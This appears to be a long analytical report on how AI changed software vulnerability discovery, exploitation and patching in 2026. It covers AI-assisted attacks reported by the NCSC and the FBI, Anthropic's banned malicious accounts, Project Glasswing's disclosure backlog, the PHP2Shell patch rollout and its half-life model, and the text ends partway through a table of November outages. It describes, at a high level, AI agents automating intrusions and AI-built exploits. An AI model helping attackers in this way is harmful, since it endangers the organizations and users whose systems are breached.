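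In July, VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity looked at flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. They had exploited only one of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. Garrity concluded that, so far, the strongest models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication had stayed steady, at roughly 200 in half a year.

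VulnCheck's 1.3% and Google's 0.23% differ partly because no two organizations record the same attacks. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in six months, more than three times as many as Google counted in eight months. The shares are useful for comparing years on the same list, but much less useful for estimating the odds that a particular flaw is dangerous.

Those odds also depend on the flaw. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers attribute this largely to research programs, which tend to aim AI at sensitive systems. One AI agent found such a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. A group of hackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in by the seventh day. Once a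 defender's discovery is public, attackers can also use it against systems that still lack the patch.

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research unit, reached a similar conclusion in October. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, addressed the fear of a "Bugmageddon" under the subtitle "Discovery ≠ Exploitation". Five days later, Talos reported that vulnerability disclosures had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities had risen only 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Microsoft's monthly release had averaged about 100 flaws before June. It contained 975 in September, three of which attackers had exploited, and 1,415 in October, one of which they had exploited.

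These early counts are bound to rise. If half of all exploited flaws are first attacked more than 80 days after publication, as VulnCheck's median implies, many attacks on the autumn's flaws won't begin until winter. But Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off eventually. The title *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) suggests that AI will at some point have worked through the old programs.

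### The rise in autumn 2026

In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

On November 24, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al.) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were using AI agents with software originally designed for authorized security tests. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

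Reports from Japan and the United States also fit this pattern. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is a daily rate about eight times higher (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Many of these breaches may have involved AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

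*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports the NCSC's judgment that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. Existing defenses still work, but organizations often fail to apply them. Those in Verizon's study had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that hackers were known to be using. An attacker with a cheap AI agent does not need a new exploit if it can try old ones on thousands of organizations until it finds those that have not fixed the flaws.

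The timing also suggests that attackers, like defenders, face deployment delays. In April, deSouza (2026) wrote in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that only responsible organizations had access to the most capable models known to the public, but wider access was inevitable. The NCSC attributes the autumn attacks largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. If that is right, many attackers waited for somebody else to package the technology, though the delay was still only a matter of months.

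The NCSC also expects attackers to go beyond old weaknesses. In its *Cyber chief*, the agency's head predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and in December the agency described a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability.

### Fast and slow parts of an attack

The best evidence on what hackers ask AI to do comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts used AI mostly to prepare for attacks, with 69% using it to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

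These shares cover only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models and about whom it had enough detail. A hacker might use ordinary software, or another company's AI, for the later stages. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, and more of them asked for help inside networks. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

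Verizon came to the compatible view that AI mainly automates and scales up techniques defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic supplied some of the data, so this is not independent confirmation. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that Verizon also warned its assessment might be obsolete by publication. Based on its own investigations, Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

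Some of the most striking gains in speed have little to do with AI. In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another. The median time for that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. In one such case, the second group still took about 70 minutes to start working in the network by hand.

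Building a reliable exploit for a difficult flaw used to be among the slowest steps in an attack. According to jericho.blog, the most potent exploits could take weeks, and AI could change that. This change has begun. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that in May 2026 Google described the first publicly documented case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a zero day, though Google may have stopped them before they could use it widely. DeSouza expects AI to put exploit development within reach of attackers of every skill level. He thinks the time between disclosure and attack has already largely vanished, and he worries more about how many exploits an organization will have to face at once.

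Other steps still depend on people. Attackers have to decide which of the machines they could enter are worth attacking, and Cisco Talos finds that they consistently pick what is exposed, accessible and valuable. AI can help them search, but the value of a company's files is harder to judge from outside. Voice phishing requires a live conversation, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access. It was the starting point in 11% of the Mandiant investigations that identified one. Email phishing, which is much easier to automate, had dropped to 6%.

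Collecting the money can take even longer. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom have to wait for its managers to decide whether to pay, and breaking in faster doesn't speed up that decision. Attackers can put more pressure on the managers by destroying the company's backups first, as Mandiant saw them do. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000.

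So a digital attack also depends partly on how fast people work, but this slows attackers less than defenders. While a criminal waits for one victim's reply, AI agents can be breaking into the next fifty. A defender who patches most machines quickly is still exposed if one that takes longer to patch gives access to the rest of the network. Spies also don't need to negotiate a ransom. In a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, hackers built a system in which an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack, from scouting the targets to stealing the data, and it broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

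## Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

Defenders were also searching old code with AI in 2026. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. It also ran the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), several partners were soon finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch the bugs.

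*Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the small German news site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without entering them in Anthropic's public records.

### From a scan to a patch

One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, making a fake bank site look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers had patched the flaw by late May.

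A finding passes through several hands on its way from the model to a patch:

1. The model scans the code and produces candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected weakness, before anyone has checked them.
2. Security researchers, usually at one of six outside firms working with Anthropic, reproduce the problem and reassess its severity. If it is real and has no fix yet, they write a report.
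3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the project's code. Many of them are volunteers.
4. The maintainers judge the report for themselves and design a patch.
5. They release the patch and may publish an advisory. Users still have to install it.

Security researchers call this private reporting coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's figures for "disclosed" flaws therefore count private reports to maintainers, as Coopersmith (2026) explained on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. Some projects ask for findings straight from the model, and for those Anthropic skips the outside check.

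By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 97. The model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws as serious, meaning high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these, found that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Maintainers had received reports of 530 serious flaws and patched 75, while another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches.

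Anthropic also stated that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Unless most of its reports went out in the two weeks before May 22, that average probably covers only the flaws that already had a patch, and so leaves out the slow ones. If each flaw took two weeks, and Anthropic had sent its reports at an even pace over the 45 days since the launch, maintainers would have patched about 70% of the reported flaws by May 22, but they had patched only 14%.

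### Six months of counts

Anthropic tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard. In its November 2 update, Anthropic (2026) reported considerably more patches but also a much longer list of unpatched flaws.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6-fold |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2-fold |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 | 2.4-fold |
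| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5-fold |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0-fold |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled because there were about 149 new reports a week and only 23 new patches. The patched share of reported flaws still doubled, from 6% to 12%.

Findings pile up both before and after they reach maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November but had passed only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already reported, but Anthropic also says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report every flaw they have confirmed. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, or 71%, nearly six times as many as they had patched. A response can be a rejection, but most maintainers were evidently reading the reports.

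They also do much of the checking. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) directly, without an outside firm's review. That share was down from 71% in May, but the number of reports sent this way had nearly tripled.

### Why the numbers are in dispute

The most persistent critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who also tracks how many AI-discovered flaws attackers exploit. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 were in the ledger, and Anthropic had marked 202 of those as fixed, but the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws.

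By November the gap had widened, with 217 fixes in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower number and concludes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. KIberblick explains that the ledger number counts only flaws marked "fixed", while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's count had risen by 208 since September.

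The higher number is probably more accurate. Garrity keeps an independent list of CVE entries that credit Anthropic, and by November it had reached 442, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A CVE entry doesn't guarantee a patch, but most projects prefer to fix a flaw before publishing it. Still, Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by keeping its two public records consistent.

In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck is therefore wrong to treat the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, who therefore received the same flaw twice, so the duplicates do justify a complaint about wasted effort. According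 to Garrity's September post, projects had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that delay lets others find flaws first.

Anthropic's rate of "true positives" was 94.2% in November, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. It also counts a flaw as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code.

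The disagreement over severity is more serious, because overloaded maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's. In Anthropic's November comparison of 1,868 findings, Claude rated 77% as high or critical and the firms rated 76%.

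Part of that agreement may come from how the findings were selected. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious flaws, so findings that a firm downgraded were less likely to be included. In May, Anthropic published results for everything the firms had checked, and the firms had confirmed only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings. Maintainers also apply their own rules, which the model doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

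Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has described checking five supposedly confirmed flaws that Mythos Preview reported in it. After hours of work, his team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Anthropic later opened a scanning service that projects can sign up for. Of the service's 34 published reports about curl, the project had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still undecided, by VulnCheck's count. One project can't represent 680, and many of the service's reports reach maintainers without any human check. But curl's experience shows that a maintainer may not consider a firm's "true positive" a vulnerability.

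Bruce Schneier (2026) raised more general doubts in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details.

The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a long number calculated from the description of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but changing the description would change the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company hasn't altered the description since publishing the hash. Anthropic therefore can't invent a discovery later to fit an earlier entry. The hash doesn't prove that a finding is a real or dangerous flaw, though, and in November the ledger had only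 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates.

### What a low patch rate shows

In November, maintainers had patched 1.7% of the candidates but 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The lower percentage is almost useless for judging maintainers, who had never heard of most candidates.

In May, the 90-day disclosure period had not run out for any report sent since the launch, so Anthropic reasonably expected many more patches. But even if all 629 patches known by November had gone to the 1,596 flaws that maintainers already knew about on May 22, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 must have been false alarms or duplicates, since nobody had checked 1,129 of the early reports before sending them. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that projects released quietly. The normal delay before disclosure can't explain why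 the remaining flaws had no known patch.

Unpatched flaws aren't necessarily being attacked, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of its 442 CVEs. But the danger grows as other people get similar tools and search the same code. Glasswing was a great success by the standard of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which finding a flaw is enough, but AI had helped open-source projects much less when measured by patches.

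KIberblick's own, smaller AI-assisted search for flaws suggests that careful checking helps get them fixed. It attaches a reproducible demonstration to every report. It had reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. That is eight findings per project, compared with an average of 7.5 for Anthropic, so the number of reports per project doesn't by itself explain the difference in fix rates. The comparison is rough because KIberblick's projects and flaws may have been easier, and its figures are self-reported.

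### A flood from all sides

An average of 7.5 reports per project would not overwhelm many maintainers by itself, but Anthropic is only one of many sources. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. The 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic are about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest come from other researchers and companies, many of them using ordinary commercial models.

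Organizations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have coped better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a model that was already publicly available. Anthropic says these results differ from its open-source results because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

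Companies can also buy more capacity to fix flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) mentions that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in one month. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings can't buy that capacity, even if Oracle and the bank both depend on the library.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for its partners' own discoveries, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from open-source scanning between April and October. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The partner figures don't show how many flaws were fixed, and outsiders can't check them as they can the ledger.

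AI caused trouble even for Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers and has both paid developers and volunteers. In May, its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports* explains that he objected to people who reported a bug and did nothing further about it, not to the use of AI. By September the kernel was approaching 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed".

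Torvalds sounded more hopeful in November. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tide might be starting to turn. He cited Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on the part of the kernel that runs small programs in isolation. Starovoitov had said that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

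This is one developer's impression of part of one project, but it fits Cisco Talos's expectation that the surge in discoveries will eventually level off. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*, Torvalds similarly calls the bugs that AI finds "short-term pain", though he warns that floods of reports can burn out small teams and solo maintainers.

### AI-written patches and their reviewers

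AI can find flaws and also write patches for them. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. At that speed, writing the first version of a patch no longer has to take two weeks.

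Getting a project to accept the patch is slower. Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities, in October 2025. In six months it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the projects' maintainers then had to decide whether to take it. CodeMender's fixes averaged about three a week, while Anthropic's reports have been going out at about 149 a week.

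Reviewers have good reason to be careful. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new risks. It also quotes a figure of roughly 44% for the share of AI coding tasks with risky results. That figure covers code generation in general, and patches that people have tested should do better, but it explains why few maintainers would accept an AI's fix without reading it.

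AI can therefore shift the backlog from writing patches to reviewing them. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains, because there were too many AI-generated patches. He told The Register that AI-related work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he reviewed. An AI patch saves a maintainer time only if checking it takes less effort than writing one. That is more likely when the patch comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, because the maintainer can then see at once that the patch does something useful, though they still have to check that it does nothing else.

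Anthropic will soon test this by giving maintainers less time. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. High or critical flaws will normally become public after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will include a candidate patch when its tools can produce one, and it promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace.

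A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws, and Anthropic expects other companies to have models like Mythos Preview before long. But if maintainers can't meet the deadline, attackers will learn about flaws that nobody has patched. Anthropic can reduce that risk by sending reports more slowly, but the 30 days won't have started for the flaws still on its own list, and the maintainers won't know about them.

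## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the outages of November: installing patches at speed

After a project releases a patch, somebody still has to install it on every affected machine. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP meant that the owners of millions of internet services had to do this at the same time. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages before sending them to visitors. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known use it, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs. Security companies nicknamed the flaws PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either one could let a stranger take control of a server.

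Less than four weeks after the PHP patches came out, one of them disrupted a classified American network, so system owners had some reason to fear installing the patches as well as being attacked.

### Twelve days to find, ten weeks to fix

A PHP developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a different bug, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to use the weakness, but nobody could find a way. The team drew up several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that employs some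 of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving toward majority decisions.

The deadlock ended when researchers using AI showed that the flaw was dangerous. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under an OpenAI program to secure open-source software. Calif reported a working attack 12 days later, on August 11. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24. The searches were not fully independent, since Calif used OpenAI's model, but several teams found the same old flaw within two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too.

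Releasing a patch took another 71 days, about six times as long as Calif's search. From August 11, everyone working on security at the foundation made the flaw their top priority, and they eventually worked nights and weekends. Like other projects, they were also dealing with a flood of reports brought on by AI. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

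| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Calif begins its audit | −12 |
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
| October 17 | First attempts to exploit it | 67 |
| October 20 | Details leak | 70 |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches | 71 |
| October 23 | Another PHP flaw becomes public | 73 |
| November 19 | PHP patches seven more critical flaws | 100 |

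Part of the ten weeks went into giving defenders a head start. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the plan was to get the patches to the companies that run the most web servers before the public heard of the flaws. OpenAI says that Wiz, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and others also prepared protections in advance. A host that installs the patch before the announcement may have no exposure window.

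The secrecy ended on October 20, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day and says it couldn't go faster because developers were still packaging the fix.

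Early the next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, published its own fixed version before anyone else's was ready. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the foundation in September, published the official changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

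Companies and governments in several countries took websites offline while they installed the patches. Scribner counted dozens of sites, and Greig counted hundreds. Switching off a website is about the fastest defense because it needs no patch or testing, but nobody can use the site in the meantime. A city can do without its website for a day more easily than a hospital can do without its booking system.

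### Why mass attacks did not follow

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the patches. By Mandiant's method, the time to exploit was minus four days. Amazon also saw some exploitation before the public announcement. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them on their own.

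OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That fits the dates, since PHP received the report 67 days before the first known attempt to exploit them. But the patch came out four days after that attempt, too late for the early discovery to protect the public in time.

Break-in attempts became widespread soon after October 21. Criminals who run Mirai, software that takes over devices and uses them for further attacks, had joined in by October 23, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). The security analyst Adrian Sanabria still knew of no breaches the following week, and as far as he could tell, none of the exploits posted online worked. The security firms Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits but had not released them.

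Whittaker credits the private distribution of patches, which largely stayed secret, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. The secrecy mattered most before October 20. After that, anyone could study the leaked video and soon the fix itself, so the difficulty of exploiting the flaws must have been the main protection. This counts against the strongest claims about AI and speed. If AI could already turn any patch into a reliable exploit overnight, working exploits should have been widespread by October 22.

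The evidence is weaker for attacks that were not detected or made public. Sanabria cites research suggesting that publicly posted exploits are a poor guide to which exploits criminals have, and victims often discover a break-in long afterward. Calif's success also shows that it was possible to build a working exploit with AI and expert help. If a hostile team of similar skill had started from the published fix, it might have had one by early November, when many servers were probably still unpatched.

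Owners had to patch every server again in November, including those they had patched within the hour in October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, describes a further flaw that became public on October 23 but was not due for a fix until November 19, which gave attackers 27 days to study it. Sanabria understood it to be less worrying than the first two. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the original fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

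### The half-life of an unpatched server

Censys, a company that scans the internet, set up the public *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* to follow the installation of the patches. It counts services that report an affected version of PHP and records when a later scan finds the same service on a fixed version. PHP released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but versions 8.1 and older get no official fix.

A simple model for this kind of count assumes that half of the remaining servers get the patch in every period of *h* days, except for a group that never gets it. If *f* is the share that is never patched, the share still unpatched after *t* days is

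*u*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life, and *f* is the floor toward which the curve falls. Two counts are enough to estimate both, if the second comes twice as long after the release as the first. If the unpatched share is *a* at the first count and *b* at the second, the floor is (*b* − *a*²) / (1 + *b* − 2*a*).

Suppose scans found 70% of servers unpatched after one week and 55% after two. The formula gives a floor of 40%. Of the 60% that will eventually get the patch, half got it in the first week and half of the rest in the second, so the half-life is seven days. Under the model, 44% will still be unpatched after four weeks. Someone who ignored the floor and assumed that 30% of the remaining servers would be patched each week, as in the first, would predict 24%. Early figures can therefore make a rollout look much more successful than it will be.

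Real rollouts only partly fit the half-life model. An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, charted the number of vulnerable systems for many flaws. For most of them, the number fell in a roughly straight line and then slowly leveled out. The leveling out fits the idea of a floor, but a half-life curve falls fastest at the beginning, so the model's predictions for the first weeks may be off. A large host can also cause a sudden drop by updating thousands of sites in an afternoon.

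Scanners also make mistakes. Linux distributors often backport fixes, which means copying them into an older version of a program without changing the version number much. A scanner that reads only the version number may count a server patched this way as vulnerable. Some servers running PHP 8.1 could be safe because a distributor backported the fix, even though the PHP project released no patch for that version.

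The half-life depends on how quickly owners hear of a flaw, find every copy of the affected program, get permission to change it, test the patch and reach a time when they can restart the server. An emergency shortens most of these steps. On October 21, government warnings and news reports brought the PHP flaws to managers' attention the same day, which an ordinary security notice rarely does.

The floor depends more on decisions that people made years before. Estimates of it for PHP vary widely:

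- VirusTotal, a security service owned by Google, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version that PHP no longer supports, according to Greig.
- Statistics from WordPress.org in October 2025 put 39% of reporting sites on PHP 8.0 or older, according to HackerTarget, a company that offers security scans.
- Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

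VirusTotal's 15% is a minimum, because many servers hide their version. The WordPress figure is a year older than the flaws, and some of those sites will have moved to a newer version since. It also covers only one kind of website and leaves out sites on PHP 8.1, which had lost support by October 2026. Talos's estimate is the highest, but its measure is the most relevant, because a server on a supported version stays vulnerable if nobody updates it.

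VirusTotal also found only 85,000 addresses reporting the newest releases available just before the emergency. Nearly nine times as many reported a version too old for any official patch. Most owners evidently did not routinely install every update, so installing the October patches would have been unusual for them.

Unsupported software is common beyond PHP. A study co-written by the computer scientist Georgios Smaragdakis examined 44.3 million internet-connected machines and found unsupported versions of popular software on more than 6 million, or about 14%.

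Owners often have good reason to stay on an old version of PHP. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* explains that an update can break their sites. Moving up one version is usually manageable, but a site that has skipped several may need substantial changes to its code. PHP also runs inside home routers, storage devices and companies' network appliances, as Sanabria points out. Their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, if it still makes them. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as strangers can't reach them from the internet, and recommends patching public websites first.

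### Automatic and manual updates

A browser or phone with automatic updates has a short half-life because its maker does nearly all the work, and the user doesn't have to know the flaw exists. The floor is mostly devices that are switched off, have updates disabled or are too old for the maker to support.

Large web hosts can do something similar for their customers. One company's engineers can update PHP for thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of PHP, so its developers wanted to reach the big hosts first. Someone who rents a bare server has to update PHP themselves or set up a program to do it. WordPress can install its own security fixes automatically, but it doesn't control the version of PHP on the server.

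Verizon's median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully roughly indicates how long manual patching takes. If the median covers only flaws that organizations eventually fixed, as it probably does, it corresponds to the model's half-life. The model's floor can be at most 74%, the share of known exploited flaws that organizations had not fully fixed, because they will fix some of those later. A company that has patched 999 of its 1,000 servers also counts as not having fully fixed the flaw.

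The table applies the model to four cases. The half-lives and floors are illustrative, except for the 43 days taken from Verizon and the 15% and 50% floors taken from the PHP estimates. The last column gives the average number of days a machine is unprotected in the first 180 days after the patch is released.

| Case | Half-life | Floor | Unpatched after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | Unprotected days per machine |
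|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | 1 day | 2% | 51% | 3% | 2% | 5 |
| Manual, low floor | 43 days | 15% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 77 |
| Manual, high floor | 43 days | 50% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 119 |
| Manual but fast, high floor | 5 days | 50% | 94% | 69% | 51% | 94 |

When the floor, the share of servers that are never patched, is high, installing patches almost nine times faster reduces exposure by only about a fifth, from 119 days to 94. Lowering the floor from 50% to 15% helps more, even if everyone else patches as slowly as before. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the servers that are never patched limit how much exposure falls when the others are patched faster.

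Giving patches to large hosts in advance has a similar limit. It works because a few companies control many servers, and a secret is safer with few people. Including the millions of small server owners would amount to a public announcement. Even the existing group was large enough for a leak and a broken embargo.

### The outages of November 12 to 17

Three weeks after the PHP emergency, several large computer systems failed within six days. In *Incidents in the news* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, collected the explanations available at the time and found no report that an attack had caused any of the failures.

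| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365 | Exchange Online, an email service | Described in a long preliminary report to customers |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Telecommunications network, leading to a nationwide halt of departures | Too many connection attempts, possibly after the installation of a new router |
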